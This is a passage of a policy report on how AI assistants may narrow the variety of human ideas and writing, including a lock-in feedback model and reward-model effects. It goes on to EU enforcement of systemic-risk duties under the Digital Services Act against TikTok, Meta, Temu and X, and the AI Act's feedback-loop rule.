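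Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original study's most famous example, a request for a metaphor involving time. Of 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, and neither team has human answers to compare with, so this result doesn't show that the models are less varied than people.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, do have a human comparison. They took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, with 1,039 essays by invited writers, and had five language models answer the same questions. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. Because larger groups have more chances of a match, they calculated the expected share of unique arguments in a sample of fixed size $m$:

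$$U_m(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{|G|-1}{m-1}.$$

$G$ is the group and $d_i$ is the number of arguments that match argument $i$. Suppose exactly two of nine writers make matching arguments. A random sample of five that includes the first writer will leave out the second half the time, so the first writer's argument counts as half unique.

By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between assistants and ordinary people. The newspaper chose its writers, presumably in part because they disagreed, and Kim and colleagues reduced each model's answers to one representative argument per debate. When the researchers asked the models for varied essays, the unique share rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced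 only about half of people's distinct arguments, and it tended to miss the narrower ones.

### What has changed outside the laboratory

The strongest field evidence comes from Change.org, a petition site. In 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before Australian users got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to estimate the tool's effect. Average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%. Raters found the writing better in petitions from users with access to the tool, but these petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

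They were also 49% longer, which complicates the result. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that length alone can change measured similarity. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained, and when they corrected for length, the difference disappeared. They also found no convergence after ChatGPT's release in answers on technical Stack Exchange sites.

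Liu and Shu list the petition study among those where length could have distorted the result, but they didn't test the embedding model that study used, and the bias can go in either direction. When they re-examined Doshi and Hauser's stories, the effect held with three other embedding models but reversed after a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the result. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the calculation in detail, or a company could choose the version that made its assistant look best.

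Wording seems to converge more than ideas do. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati and colleagues, 2025), having language models rewrite people's texts reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50% but kept the core content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. The programs' wording grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the similarity of their approaches to the problems didn't change significantly. Contests with more AI-written code did have slightly more similar approaches, so some narrowing of ideas remains possible.

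Burtch suggests that people choose the method themselves and leave details such as variable names to the assistant. If so, the variety of ideas could fall as people delegate more of the thinking.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

These studies measure how assistants affect people, but people's writing also shapes later assistants. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

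Their mathematical model has one assistant and $N-1$ people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new observation with some random error. People then combine their own evidence with the assistant's last stated belief, and the assistant combines its evidence with everyone's beliefs. If $p_t$ is the confidence that a person's or the assistant's own observations justify by round $t$, their total confidence follows

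$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\, q^{\text{person}}_t.$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ is how much the assistant trusts each person, and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the assistant. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

People treat the assistant as an independent source even though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. Every two rounds, the feedback from earlier beliefs is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs converge to the truth if this product is at most 1 and never do if it is greater.

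Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11. The product, 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, is 1.21, so the echo grows by 21% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, the echo of everyone's first observations has about 13,800 times the weight of one new observation, so new evidence barely matters. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the echo fades.

The result depends on how trust changes with the number of users, so having a billion users doesn't necessarily make lock-in almost certain. If the assistant gives all 100 people together the weight of a single person, $\lambda_1$ is 0.01 and the product equals $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant more than themselves, whatever the group's size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person may fall as the group grows. The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the final belief will be. If 100 people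 start with independent errors, the errors mostly cancel, and the group could lock in a belief close to the truth. An error that most people share at the start would be more dangerous.

The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people with opinions on a political or social question and the authority they consulted. The authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work through conversation as well as through equations. However, the researchers instructed the agents to trust the authority, and one small model played every part. New evidence could break the loop in real life, but the agents received none.

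Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree and measured variety by how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. For moral, political and religious concepts, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active users, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

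The timing fits the hypothesis, but these messages show what people asked about, not necessarily what they believed. A new version could also have changed what people used the assistant for. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

A related problem is model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text that other models wrote. Lock-in could happen even if the models kept improving on every ordinary test, because retraining can settle into a stable but harmful state.

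### Rewarding variety in training

Companies train assistants partly with reward models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer in a sample and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Kim and colleagues found that automated evaluators of human preferences favored common arguments. Training an assistant to get the highest score can therefore lead it to give everybody the same answer because of a tiny or mistaken difference in scores.

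A company could add a penalty for sameness. Suppose an assistant can suggest ten story ideas. One scores 8.1 and the other nine score 8.0. If $p_i$ is how often it suggests idea $i$ and $s_i$ is that idea's score, the company could maximize

$$\sum_i p_i s_i - w\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The second sum is the chance that two users get the same idea.

| Weight on variety, $w$ | How often users get the top idea | Average score | Chance that two users get the same idea |
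|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 100% | 8.10 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 8.06 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 8.02 | 11% |

Adding variety lowers quality very little here because the ideas are almost equally good. A hard limit on the last column would be easier to enforce than a weight, since a company could estimate that column from its logs. Separate limits for each company would also protect the wider population. If every company kept matches between its own users below 10%, two users of different assistants couldn't match more than 10% of the time either.

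The weak point of a limit on similar answers is deciding which answers match. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more original metaphors. The embeddings of the answers became much more varied and the share of answers with the most common idea fell, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A company could therefore meet a limit based on embeddings largely by varying its assistant's phrasing.

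### Matching the spread of human views

On contested questions, a company could aim for the range of views that people hold. If $h_i$ is the share of people with view $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of answers that favor it, the limit could be

$$\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-h_i| \le c.$$

If people are split 60–40 and the assistant always takes the majority's side, the left-hand side is 0.4. The assistant could bring it to zero by arguing the majority's side to a random 60% of users and the minority's side to the rest. This would treat users arbitrarily and help none of them understand the disagreement. Explaining both sides to everyone would be better, even though all the answers would then be alike.

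For opinions, the relevant outcome is therefore what people believe after the conversation. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with language models shifted people's beliefs on a broad range of topics, with no significant overall difference between models, so a choice of several assistants may add little variety. But beliefs can shift without converging, so a regulator would also need to compare the spread of beliefs before and after. Matching today's views also has the baseline problem that arose with social media feeds, because assistants may already have influenced those views.

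### Treating a response as a policy

Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. The document asks Claude to treat a response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This helps when a few senders have bad intentions. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most probably want to stay safe, and an answer can be right for the group even if one of them means harm.

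This instruction has the assistant decide for a population instead of one user, but it doesn't by itself protect variety. In the example with ten ideas, giving all 1,000 people the top idea yields a total score of 8,100, while dividing the people evenly among the ten ideas yields 8,010. An assistant that adds up the benefit to each person will therefore give everyone the same idea. To choose differently, it would have to count the similarity of the answers as a harm in itself. It could then pick at random among good ideas, without knowing what it had said in other conversations.

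*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that a rule for answering has to work even if users largely know what it is. Its example is a user who claims to be a nurse to get medical information. Picking story ideas at random to add variety may not pass this test, because users who know about it can keep asking until they see an idea they like. If they share tastes, their stories will become alike again.

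### When similar answers are good

Some questions should get the same answer every time. If 1,000 people ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, giving them different answers would be dangerous. A limit on how similar answers can be would have to exempt questions with one right answer, and someone would have to identify them. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to sort real requests and found 26,070 that were open-ended and 8,817 that weren't. Many requests are a mixture. For example, if someone asks how to treat back pain, several treatments may be reasonable and others useless.

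Similarity can also be convenient or harmless. By May 2026, 92% of the Kaggle programs that set a starting number for their random choices used 42, a reference to a joke in a science fiction novel. Most programmers don't care which number they use. But Burtch warns that many individually acceptable suggestions can create a shared risk, as when thousands of projects come to depend on the same software component.

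There is no agreed standard for how much variety is healthy. The amount of variety before ChatGPT isn't an obvious baseline, because it was already changing. Liu and Shu found that left-wing and right-wing users of two Reddit forums wrote increasingly alike between 2019 and 2022, and that this convergence stopped before ChatGPT arrived. A regulator who compared 2019 with 2023 could have wrongly blamed AI for the change.

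Corpus and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing people with and without access to an assistant over the same period. As with feeds, a regulator could limit the difference in similarity between the two groups instead of the level of similarity, but this would miss any spillover to people without access.

This comparison is also becoming harder. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers but abandoned the comparison because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

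## European Union law: duties to assess and reduce systemic risk

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms to assess their own services for "systemic risks" at least once a year and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, then decides whether a platform's assessment and measures are adequate. The Act sets no numerical threshold for how polarized voters may become or how varied a society's writing should be. A legislature would struggle to choose one, because nobody has agreed on the right levels.

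### Harm that no individual can claim for

European law often protects people by giving them individual rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that this approach misses some of the harm AI can do. Individual harm happens to one person, such as an applicant whom a credit model wrongly refuses. Collective harm happens to members of a group, such as applicants of one ethnicity whom the model refuses too often. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections, and can affect people who have never used the system.

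Suppose a feed changes the votes of 0.2% of 10 million voters, and those 20,000 votes decide an election. No voter can prove that the feed changed her vote. Even if one could, a court might find that she had lost very little, and she might be happy with her new opinion. Voters who don't use the feed didn't get a fair election either, but they have no decision about themselves to contest.

Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law. Her proposals include compulsory impact assessments, public monitoring, and rights to information and access to courts that don't depend on showing personal harm. The Digital Services Act contains a version of the first two.

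### What the largest platforms must do

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them (Peers, 2026). On November 6, 2026, the Commission listed 28 such services, including YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's shop and Wikipedia. It had added ChatGPT on August 31 as a search engine with 159 million monthly users. The duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of December.

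The threshold applies to each service separately. Ten services with 40 million users each would all fall below it, even if they ran the same ranking software.

Article 34 requires platforms to assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

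Platforms must also consider harm that is foreseeable but has not yet occurred, and how their recommender systems contribute to it. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation, so path dependence is at least a factor.

A platform must also assess systemic risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without this assessment. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. The Commission didn't have to prove that the app had made anyone addicted, which probably helps explain why the case moved so quickly.

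Under Article 35, platforms must reduce the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective." Suppose that 100,000 teenagers a week see at least 50 videos in a row about sadness. One change to the feed would cut this to 90,000 without reducing viewing time. Another would cut it to 20,000 but reduce viewing time by 3%. Both are effective in that they lower the number. Whether the platform may stop at 90,000 depends on what the Commission, and eventually a court, considers proportionate.

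Every year, the platform must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform then publishes its risk assessment and the audit, with confidential parts removed. The process is slow, as the first platforms assessed their risks in August 2023 and the public didn't see the reports until November 2024.

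Article 40 lets outside researchers apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. A national regulator vets each application and sends the request to the platform. This system has been running since October 2025. Researchers could use it to get the results of experiments a platform has already run, but they can't require the platform to run new ones. Platforms therefore still decide whether to run the community experiments that would measure the effect of changing everyone's feed.

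### One risk, from assessment to investigation

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes." In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission describes a feedback loop: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Officials said such videos could look harmless in isolation but do damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable people.

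TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, though the Commission thinks it analyzed them badly. To reduce the risks, TikTok used "dispersion" techniques to vary the feed and let users refresh it or mark a video "not interested." The Commission concluded that dispersion doesn't work, refreshing helps only briefly, and marking videos "not interested" stops working after a while.

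To check whether such tools work, an auditor would want to compare similar users with and without them. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A tenth of all users is far more than such a comparison requires, and a platform that already suspects serious harm has a strong reason not to withhold a safeguard from anyone.

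The Commission relied on TikTok's internal documents and about 20,000 videos, which it analyzed with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin quotes an official who said the investigators didn't need the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission hasn't set a maximum number of similar videos in a row, but it wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. An inspector could check that change much more easily than a change in users' mental health.

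A platform can also report the same risk year after year without reducing it much. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these ads generated billions of impressions in the EU. Impressions measure only exposure, so a regulator would also need data on how much money people lost.

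In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission describes a more basic problem with the shopping site Temu, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu also failed to properly assess how its recommender system and influencer promotions could spread illegal products, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*.

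The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promises to use "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures work. An obvious metric is the share of illegal items in a random sample of products. If 30 of 200 sampled products were illegal, the estimated share would be 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. Repeating the test after a change would show whether the share had fallen, but the Commission would still have to decide what share is acceptable.

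### Where the cases stand

Some of the Commission's cases concern transparency, such as giving researchers access to data, and others concern systemic risk itself. The table shows the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Company | Subject | Type of case | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Verification badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Transparency | €120 million fine, December 2025; under challenge in court |
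| TikTok | Advertising archive | Transparency | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to data | Transparency | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| Temu | Assessment of illegal products | Systemic risk | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| Temu | Measures against illegal products | Systemic risk | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| AliExpress | Unsafe and counterfeit products | Systemic risk | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
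| TikTok | Addictive design | Systemic risk | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Systemic risk | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Systemic risk | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Systemic risk | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |
| X | Grok (its AI chatbot) and recommender systems | Systemic risk | Investigation since January 2026 |
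| TikTok | Elections | Systemic risk | Proceedings since December 2024 |

Preliminary findings are accusations, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless." Those findings concern features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission thinks can put users into "autopilot mode." In its July findings, the Commission made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

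Both fines for systemic risk concern products for sale. This kind of risk is the easiest to prove, because an inspector can buy a toy and test it against safety law. The cases about feeds are harder and have taken longer. The Commission opened its first proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, more than 32 months before it issued the findings on rabbit holes.

Enforcement has made the least progress on harm to elections, the clearest example of societal harm in Smuha's sense. The Commission opened the TikTok case after Romania's presidential election in late 2024, and almost two years later its list showed no preliminary findings on elections. Rabbit holes and addictive design mostly harm individual users, so investigators can look for evidence in their viewing histories. Harm to an election is harder to establish because no record shows how the vote would have turned out with a different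 feed.

The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion, many times the largest fine so far.

### A rule about feedback loops in the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

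High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, so the rule could cover a lending model that learns continually from the loans it approves. But many lenders use a fixed model for a year and then train a replacement on the data it produced. This creates the same feedback loop, but a developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because neither model keeps learning after release.

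Social media feeds, shop rankings and rent-setting software generally aren't on the high-risk list. The entries on policing cover assessments of individuals, so software that forecasts crime by location, the standard example of a runaway feedback loop, seems to fall outside the rule too. The rule is also limited to biased outputs, so it doesn't cover the loss of variety when a thousand people get the same good story idea, because none of those answers is biased.

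The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That summer, the EU adopted a regulation postponing it, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and published the regulation nine days before that date. The rule will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the lateness of the technical standards, which is one reason for the delay. No published standard seems to include a test for Article 15(4) yet.

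A test could start with a known error and measure whether retraining makes it larger. Suppose a credit model underestimates one group's chance of repayment by 5 percentage points, and each round of retraining multiplies the error by $k$:

$$b_{t+1} = k\,b_t.$$

After five rounds, the error falls to 1.6 points if $k$ is 0.8 but grows to 8.1 if $k$ is 1.1. A standard could require $k$ to be below 1, but a developer who could cheaply reduce it from 0.9 to 0.5 would arguably have to do so, because the law requires reduction as far as possible. Lenders would have difficulty measuring $k$ because they don't see whether the people they refused would have repaid.

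The same amendments let developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* specifically mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations." It also states that this permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

### Vagueness and self-assessment

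The Digital Services Act doesn't define "systemic risk," so a platform can't calculate in advance whether it complies. A European Board of national regulators publishes a yearly report on these risks, which could define them more precisely. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board must examine platforms' own assessments critically and draw on academic and civil society research to advance this kind of regulation.

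One reply is that no single number would suit both a shop and a video app, and that the duties become clearer as the Commission decides cases. After the Temu decision, every platform knows that general information about its industry isn't enough. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, thinks the TikTok findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. A case can also lead to a more precise rule. In September 2026, while it was still investigating TikTok, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reported that, according to officials, the investigation had directly inspired this provision. This seems a sensible way to develop a rule, but it's hard on the first company investigated, especially when the tests are secret.

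Another objection is that platforms assess their own risks. They have the best data but also a financial reason to find only small risks, and they choose and pay their auditors. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections "sobering" and stresses that the system depends on transparency.

The Act has some protections against this. For instance, it bars auditors who sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. The Commission also fined Temu for a bad risk assessment in itself. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises." Temu disagrees with the decision.

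These protections are better at detecting careless assessments than careful ones that measure the wrong thing. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews platforms' second round of reports on elections and civic discourse against four benchmarks, one of which is whether anyone can measure the effects of the platforms' mitigations. Regulators could adopt the same benchmark by requiring each report to give figures from before and after every mitigation, with a comparison group where possible.

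### Pressure on lawful speech

US officials object that the Act censors lawful speech, including speech by Americans. In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the Act pushes platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide and suppress political opinions. The report's best-known example is a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. When the Commission fined X that December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people.

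In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine at the EU's General Court. The Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The objection doesn't depend on officials ordering anyone to delete a post, because platforms have a financial reason to hide too much. A platform with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for doing too little about a vaguely defined risk, but it loses almost nothing by hiding a lawful post that might contribute to one.

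European regulators answer that the Act doesn't involve rulings on individual posts, and that removing too much is itself a systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the Board's report repeats both points, and describes this as a tactical response to American criticism. The fine on X concerned its badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers, not the opinions people posted.

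This is a good defense of the fines so far, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives. A filter might hide 10,000 harmful posts and 4,000 lawful ones, and the Act gives no rule for weighing one against the other. None of the three fines was for removing too much, so platforms have more reason to fear removing too little.

The risk to speech also depends on the remedy. If TikTok gave less weight to viewing time, the change would apply to videos on any subject and from any political side. A duty to protect civic discourse poses a greater risk, because the Commission may have to decide which kinds of lawful political content cause harm in order to enforce it. It could reduce this risk by applying the same rules on amplification to all posts, whatever their viewpoint, though even a neutral rule can affect some opinions more than others.
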